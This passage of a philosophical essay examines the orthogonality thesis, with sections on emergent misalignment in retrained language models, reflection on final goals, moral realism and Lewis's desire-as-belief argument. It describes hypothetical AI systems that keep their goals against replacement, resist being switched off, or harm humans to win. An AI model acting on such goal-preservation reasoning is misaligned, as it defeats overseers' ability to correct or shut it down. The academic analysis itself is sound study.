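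Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate requirements for beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions in several theories of representation, including theories based on the information a state carries, its causes, or its function. If they are right, models meet the first requirement for having desires. Dispositions to act are harder to establish, as the writing competition suggests. Altering the internal state itself, as List's account of control suggests, is a stronger test than probing.

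### Retraining a model's aims

Retraining can change the preferences a model expresses. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes of simulated groups of American citizens. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The training also discouraged other changes to the network's activity on ordinary text. The model's tendency to name its highest-utility option on open questions fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that retraining similarly brought a model's choices close to whichever level of financial risk tolerance the researchers specified.

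The orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect this kind of flexibility, but the flexibility concerns preferences expressed in choices, and retraining sometimes changes much more than anyone intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes this as bad behaviour on unrelated tasks that can result from training a model on narrow material, such as insecure computer code. In the 2026 paper's experiment, training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

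The researchers then took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original model and pushed the retrained model's activity towards it as the model answered. The honesty score rose to between 75 and 79 per cent, higher than before the retraining, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to between 21 and 24 per cent. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because changing the internal state changed the behaviour. But honesty in this experiment is a way of answering, and the pattern need not represent any outcome that the model is trying to bring about.

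The broad effect appears in many kinds of model, even when the retraining changes the network only very slightly. Researchers still disagree about why it spreads so far. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity when it read a question before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Perhaps the training partly brings out associations the model had already learned. If so, the new "aims" may be closer to a style or a character than to a final goal.

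It is less clear whether the model stays as capable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the usual score for emergent misalignment does not separate bad values from a general loss of ability, and that the score changes substantially when a different judge grades the same answers. The study therefore compares each narrow dataset with a matched harmless one, and measures capability alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Without such a comparison, it would be unclear whether a model gives bad financial advice because it has bad values or because it has lost ability.

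If capability does survive, emergent misalignment fits the orthogonality thesis well, since much the same skills can then serve very different apparent aims. The fact that changing one trait also changed many others does not count against the thesis, because those links are between values, and the thesis is about how values relate to intelligence. Suppose nobody could train a model to write insecure code without also making it cruel. That would be a serious problem for developers who want only the first trait, but it would not make the model less intelligent or show that no other design could have one trait without the other. If capability fell every time, that would be harder to reconcile with the thesis, though crude retraining could damage a network whatever values it taught.

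More capable models have more similar preferences, which looks like the strongest experimental evidence against the claim that intelligence and goals can be combined freely. Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities converge as models improve, and Wang and colleagues found a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models' preferences over types of question. The correlations were lower for occupational tasks, at around 0.5 to 0.6. If intelligence itself caused the convergence, that would support opponents of the orthogonality thesis. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on much the same text, and it is hard to separate these explanations by studying existing models. Separating them would require training equally capable models on very different material and checking whether their preferences still converged.

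## Whether an agent that can reflect would keep arbitrary goals

More capable language models may have similar preferences only because they learned from much the same text. Some philosophers expect intelligent agents to converge for a different reason, which is that agents can reflect on their goals. People can ask whether what they want is worth wanting, and they sometimes change their minds. If every real agent can do this, and doing it well leads away from goals like making paperclips, then the orthogonality thesis is false of real agents, even if it is true of planning programs.

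### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI endangers humanity from two premises:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The argument's conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. The first premise is believable because people imagine a machine with more of the intelligence humans have, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find means to a given goal. Because the word has a different sense in each premise,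 the premises do not support the conclusion.

They then try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it, so an intellect far greater than hers should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the danger becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person and threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a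 machine that could reconsider its problem as the general does could also question its goals.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who warn about AI suppose that the program could work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They also suppose that it would never conclude that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can work out what is relevant to its situation would not also realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

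But relevance depends on one's goal. Robbing a bank is relevant to winning, whereas the honour of winning fairly is relevant only to someone who cares about honour. The example of the general does not quite support their case either. She gives up a battle, which was an instrumental goal, because she still wants to win the war, and she does not have to ask whether the war is worth winning.

Müller and Cannon also ask whether a machine could see what is right but have no motive to do it, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether one that did would be dangerous. The pure predictor suggests that a superintelligence could lack motivation, in which case the danger would come from whoever or whatever acted on its forecasts. But a machine that knows killing is wrong and goes on making paperclips lacks only a moral motive. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who assumes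 such a machine can exist no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That is true of the argument about danger, but assuming that great intelligence can exist without moral motives already assumes much of the thesis.

### The ability to reflect and the motive to change

The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the standard argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since people can, and he leaves open how often it would. He expects that reflection would rarely lead it to change that goal.

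Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It is still a paperclip maximiser while it deliberates, so it asks which goal would lead to more paperclips. The answer will usually be its current goal, so it would switch only in unusual cases, such as when a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched.

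Häggström answers the Go example by noting that a claim might be "accessible" to an agent in the sense that the agent can consider it, or in the sense that the agent can conclude it is true. A superintelligence could consider any claim that a person can, but it might be unable to conclude that the claim is true, possibly because of its intelligence. For instance, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts includes the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games the program wins, this claim is false, because the number of wins is one of the things that stay equal.

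Müller and Cannon surely meant a "utility" that does not depend on the program's goals. Häggström replies that such a utility could be defined by the number of violations of the Ten Commandments, or by the world's total pleasure minus its suffering. The program could then agree that killing everyone has negative utility and still have no reason to care. This thought would change its behavior only if some kind of value motivated every agent that understood it.

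Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that is the best moral reasoner in the world and writes excellent papers on ethics. The thesis requires only that the machine might not care what it morally ought to do. So an agent might be able to reconsider a goal without having a motive to change it.

But people change their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would not. He suggests that a person's final goals may really be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to accept, because hunger strikers pursue a cause at the expense of food. They still feel hungry, but they seem to want the cause for its own sake. Dung also suggests that the process that gives an AI its goals may be separate from its reasoning in a way that has no human parallel.

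Häggström offers the better explanation that people do not clearly know their final goals, if they have any. They try different aims until one suits them. A commenter in the online discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* similarly holds that ethical reasoning weighs a person's desires against each other and cannot create a wholly new one.

This explanation also limits the reply to Müller and Cannon, because an agent with several competing aims lacks the fixed standard that one definite goal provides for judging every proposed change. The language models whose choices seem to reflect several rankings might be like this, and reflection could change them a great deal. Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing an agent's goal as moving through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects, and perhaps eventually settling. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality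 thesis is true, but in only one place if one objective morality moves every intelligent agent. There could also be a moderate number of places to settle, in which case the agent's starting point would matter.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason never had paperclips as its final goal, and that its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is circular, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what is in dispute.

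The example of the planner whose goal is a replaceable function *U* avoids this circularity. Suppose *U* counts paperclips, and an engineer gives the planner the option of replacing *U* with a function that scores ecosystems. The planner evaluates this option like any other, by predicting how many paperclips would result. It predicts fewer paperclips if *U* is replaced, so it keeps *U*, without judging whether paperclips are worth making. Someone who thinks a sufficiently intelligent version would change its goal anyway must explain what would interrupt or override this calculation.

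### Whether it is irrational to drop a goal

Häggström and Dung both assume that an agent normally has an instrumental reason to keep its goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the stronger view that an entity caring only about maximising a utility function would never knowingly alter that function.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. In their view, dropping a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means required for any goal the agent has.

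Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing the button, wakes up with no interest in the wall, and does no more painting. It is hard to find a time at which she had the goal and failed to pursue it, since she worked towards it on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

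The natural objection is that she failed on the first day. She still wanted a blue wall and knew she would not get one without pressing the button, so pressing it was a necessary means. Southan and colleagues think a goal is a special case. It is normally irrational for someone to ensure that she will lack the means to her end, but if she will lack the end itself, none of her goals goes unachieved.

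The "wide-scope" view of instrumental reason gives them some support. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* explains this as a requirement either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. Someone who plans to run a marathon but never trains can meet the requirement by training or by giving up the marathon, and the requirement doesn't favour either option.

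Whether this applies to a paperclip maximiser depends on what kind of goal it has. Some goals matter to people only while they have them. Someone who wants cake tomorrow usually wouldn't mind losing her appetite for it tonight. Other goals are about how the world turns out, whatever the person later comes to want. A mother will refuse a pill that would make her stop caring about her children, even though she wouldn't mind afterwards, because she wants them to be safe and expects them to be less safe if she takes it.

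The planner resembles the mother. Let *U*₀ be its present utility function, which counts the paperclips made each day, and let *s*ₜ be the state of the world on day *t*. The planner chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ *U*₀(*s*ₜ).

If the planner can make 1,000 paperclips a day for 100 days, it scores 100,000 by keeping its goal and 1,000 by abandoning the goal after the first day and making no more paperclips. The sum includes the days after the goal is gone, so the planner keeps the goal. Southan and colleagues would in effect leave those days out when they ask whether the machine has failed by its own standards. That may be the right way to judge whether an agent is irrational, but it does not describe what this planner computes.

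The philosopher Gallow also finds that instrumental rationality favours preserving desires. He considers a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown, and argues that even if someone picked them at random, Sia's choices would be biased towards keeping them. This bias doesn't rule out changes of goal, but it supports Häggström's expectation that they would be exceptions.

Even if Southan and colleagues are right, their argument does little to support the view that reflection leads to better goals. They claim that dropping a goal is permissible, not that agents have reason to do it. A paperclip maximiser could rationally become a staple maximiser, or remain as it is. Their conclusion makes it harder to predict that machines will protect their goals, but it still allows a machine to have any goal. A critic of the orthogonality thesis would have to establish ends-rationality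 and show that it comes with intelligence.

### Moral knowledge and moral motives

Reasons for choosing one end over another might come from objective moral truths. Dung sets out an argument, which he credits to earlier work by Häggström, that a superintelligence would have to follow them:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
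3. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is morally required is motivated to do it (motivational internalism).
4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

Both premises, moral realism and internalism, have considerable support among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism, about 41 per cent internalism, and 45 per cent its opposite, externalism. So at most about 41 per cent could favour both premises, and Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

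Many internalists also hold weaker views than the argument needs. Some think moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others think a stronger desire, such as a desire for paperclips, can outweigh a moral motive.

Dung grants the strongest form of internalism and argues that the conclusion still does not follow. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice about right and wrong but never be moved by it. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. A strong internalist can accept that she could exist, but must deny that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. She may use "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, or she may lack the full concept. Likewise, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it did not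 make a genuine moral judgement.

This reply also weakens the second premise. If being motivated is part of judging that something is wrong, a machine that answers every moral question correctly may still not be making moral judgements. Its intelligence alone would not guarantee moral knowledge in the sense the argument requires.

A critic could say that the professor has failed to understand something, so the problem isn't just about words. On a view associated with Kant, anyone who fully understands that an act is right is moved by that understanding. Bostrom's fallback is that an agent could plan superbly without being able to grasp moral facts fully, just as a colour-blind physicist can measure wavelengths and predict which objects other people will call red without seeing red as they do.

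A machine whose plans affect people has to predict how they will react, but it could do this by knowing what they believe about right and wrong, without understanding morality itself. A historian can work out which insults would have led to a duel without feeling any loyalty to the duellists' code of honour. The missing faculty would matter to the orthogonality thesis only if a machine could not predict or plan well without it.

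Such a machine would outplan everyone whether or not it is called a superintelligence. Müller and Cannon could say that it is not one in their sense, because people surpass it in an important area.

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of moral realism, knowable moral truths and an internalism strong enough for those truths to move every intelligent agent. He is sceptical of it, but accepts that it would defeat most of his case if it were true. He adds that even then, superintelligence might not be safe for people. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace human beings with matter arranged to experience more pleasure than they can.

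Peter Railton makes a weaker claim about how agents learn. As Dung reports, Railton uses evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to other features depend on each other. For instance, a child who learns to notice that she has hurt someone also learns something about other minds. If Railton is right, it may be hard to remove a generally intelligent system's moral sensitivity without damaging many of its other abilities.

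This would make moral competence more likely in intelligent machines, but Railton does not claim that they can't be built any other way. Dung adds that moral competence is an ability, while the orthogonality thesis concerns goals. A successful confidence trickster, for example, is very sensitive to other people's hopes and fears. Railton's hypothesis would look stronger if narrow retraining that made a language model behave badly always damaged its other abilities, but it is not yet clear whether it does.

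Dung thinks a critic of the thesis must show that having or learning certain abilities requires certain goals. Reinforcement learning seems to provide evidence against this, because developers can train a system to do well by almost any reward function. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever. A reward function need not be the trained system's own goal, so these results mainly show that competence can serve many different targets. Dung also leaves open whether training on such a wide range of rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

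### Whether a belief about value could be a desire

The argument from moral knowledge needs internalism to connect belief to motivation. The connection would be closer if some desires were themselves beliefs about what is good. The planner chooses actions by combining probabilities *P* with utilities *U*. If *U* were a set of beliefs, an agent that improved its beliefs would also correct its goals, so its goals could not vary independently of its beliefs.

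David Lewis tried to refute this idea in papers of 1988 and 1996. He worked with a precise version called the desire-as-belief thesis. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) states it as the claim that an agent desires any proposition *A* exactly as strongly as it believes that *A* would be good. The proposition that *A* would be good is written *A*°, pronounced "A halo". If *C* measures belief and *V* measures desire, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

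*V*(*A*) = *C*(*A*°).

Lewis combined this with evidential decision theory, in which the value of *A* is the average value of the ways *A* could come true, weighted by how likely each would be if *A* were true:

*V*(*A*) = Σ *C*(*w* | *A*) · *V*(*w*).

Here *w* ranges over complete ways the world could be. Suppose the agent learns that *A* is true. The probabilities *C*(*w* | *A*) already assumed *A*, so they stay the same. If the values of the worlds also stay the same, so does *V*(*A*). By the desire-as-belief thesis, the agent's belief in *A*° must then stay the same too, which means that

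*C*(*A*° | *A*) = *C*(*A*°).

So *A* and *A*° must be probabilistically independent. If the thesis holds for every rational state of belief, they must remain independent whatever the agent learns. But suppose the agent learns that at least one of them is true. This raises *C*(*A*°), because it eliminates some of the cases in which *A*° is false. It leaves *C*(*A*° | *A*) unchanged, because *A* already implies that at least one is true. The two probabilities are no longer equal, which contradicts the thesis. The contradiction arises for every agent except those already certain that *A* is true, that *A* would be good, or that *A* would not be good.

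For example, suppose a woman wonders whether her brother will take a job abroad and whether it would be good if he did. She gives the four possibilities these probabilities:

| | Taking it would be good | Taking it would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the job | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| He turns it down | 0.3 | 0.2 |

She believes to degree 0.6 that her brother's taking the job would be good. If his taking it has value 1 when good and 0 otherwise, she also desires it to degree 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A friend who knows the facts then tells her only that her brother is not turning down a bad job. This rules out the bottom right-hand case and leaves a total of 0.8. Her belief that taking the job would be good rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. But she has learned nothing about how things would go if he took it, so her desire stays at 0.6.

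Huw Price replied in 1989 that desire should match a conditional belief. How much the woman wants her brother to take the job should depend on how likely it is to be good if he takes it, or *C*(*A*° | *A*). This probability is 0.6 both before and after the friend's remark, so the contradiction disappears. *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) similarly proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. Broome argues that this claim is consistent with decision theory and acceptable to both Hume's followers and their opponents. The claim therefore does not settle whether the woman wants the outcome because she believes it is good, or counts it as good because she wants it.

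Richard Bradley and Christian List proposed a different repair, which separates propositions about facts from propositions about value. The friend's remark was partly about what her brother would do and partly about whether the job was good. They argue that if desire has to match belief only for factual propositions, and the agent learns only facts, then desire-as-belief is compatible with the requirement that learning *A* leaves the desire for *A* unchanged.

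But facts alone can still make desire and belief differ under the averaging formula. Suppose the job would be good if and only if the firm is honest, and the friend says that the brother is not turning down an honest firm, which rules out the bottom left-hand case. The woman's belief that taking the job would be good falls to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, but her desire stays at 0.6. The repair seems to need beliefs about goodness that do not depend on facts like the firm's honesty, but ordinary beliefs about goodness often do.

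Other philosophers have questioned the rest of Lewis's argument. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests two replies for his opponents. They could adopt a version of causal decision theory, which does not weight outcomes as his proof requires, or hold that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents. *Desire Beyond Belief* points to a loophole if what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, because *A*° may then stand for a different proposition after the agent learns something. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, defend a version of the desire-as-belief thesis that allows several levels of goodness. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the original proof rests on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles.

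Lewis's result is therefore an obstacle to the simplest way of identifying desires with beliefs, but not to every way. Even if his opponents showed that a rational agent's desires can be beliefs about what is good, they would not have refuted the orthogonality thesis. They would also have to show that every intelligent agent's desires are like this, including those of a planner whose *U* counts paperclips and which has no beliefs about goodness.

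### Norms that come with being an agent

Christine Korsgaard tries to derive norms from agency itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions a modest idea of this kind, that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to intend, desire or act. If someone says she is trying to get to Rome but never does anything to get there, even with a free ticket in her hand, the best explanation may be that she isn't trying. Korsgaard argues that acting commits an agent to much more.

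Korsgaard's argument, developed in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009), begins with reflection. A person who notices a desire can ask whether to act on it, and the desire's strength does not settle this. She needs a reason, and treating something as a reason means accepting a principle that would apply in similar cases. If she always gave in to her strongest impulse, Korsgaard thinks, the impulses would produce her movements and there would be no agent apart from them. Acting therefore means governing oneself by principles one could will as universal laws. Korsgaard adds that anyone who values anything must value her own capacity to choose ends and, because reasons are shared among people, must value the same capacity in others.

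If all of this is right, a paperclip maximiser that kills people for the iron in their blood violates a norm that it is committed to by being an agent. Much depends on the last steps of the argument. A requirement to act on universal principles would not rule out maximising paperclips, since "turn all available metal into paperclips" is a general principle. The machine also seems able to value its capacity to choose and plan only as a means of making more paperclips. It could value other agents' capacities for the same reason, and only as long as they were useful.

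Korsgaard also has to allow for bad actions. She compares the norms of agency to the standards for a house, which is supposed to provide shelter. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but still a house. If a paperclip maximiser is a bad agent in the same way, it is still an agent, and the orthogonality thesis can include it. To exclude it, she would have to say that it is so defective that it does not act at all.

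In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch accepts for the sake of argument that agency involves such norms, but asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which closely resembles an agent but lacks the aim that supposedly makes something an agent. Telling a shmagent that it is not really acting gives it no reason to change. Similarly, a man might move chess pieces around because he likes the patterns they make. If a bystander objects that he is not really playing chess because he is not trying to win, he can agree and carry on.

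Defenders of Korsgaard's approach reply that people can give up chess but not agency. Luca Ferrero argues that even asking whether to be an agent is an exercise of agency, so nobody can raise the question from outside agency. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not by itself give anyone a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess may have no reason to care who wins.

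The orthogonality thesis depends on whether a shmagent that is very good at prediction and planning could exist, not on whether it could justify being one. Ferrero's reply applies to someone who asks for a justification, but a paperclip maximiser can calculate how to get more steel without asking why it should be an agent. Korsgaard's argument is about the commitments of beings that act for reasons, and it gives no grounds for thinking that only such beings could be good at planning.

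### The thesis under reason-based definitions

If agency requires only the ability to examine one's goals, the orthogonality thesis still holds. A planner can represent other goals, work out what would follow from adopting each, and keep the one it has. This definition excludes simple habit learners, which cannot represent an alternative goal, but it does not restrict which goals an agent can have.

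The thesis is harder to defend if an agent must also adopt and drop its final goals in response to reasons that apply whatever it wants. How much harder depends on the reasons. If they require only that an agent's aims be consistent, an agent can have making paperclips as its final goal. If everyone has a decisive reason not to kill people for their iron, an agent could still make paperclips for their own sake, but only within moral limits. An unlimited paperclip maximiser would then not be an agent, so the thesis would be false of it.

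However, the machine could still predict, plan and pursue paperclips as effectively as before, though people would need another word for it. Proving such a machine impossible would require showing that nothing can become very good at prediction and planning without also becoming responsive to reasons about ends. Railton's argument comes closest of those considered here, but he claims only that the two kinds of learning may be hard to separate.
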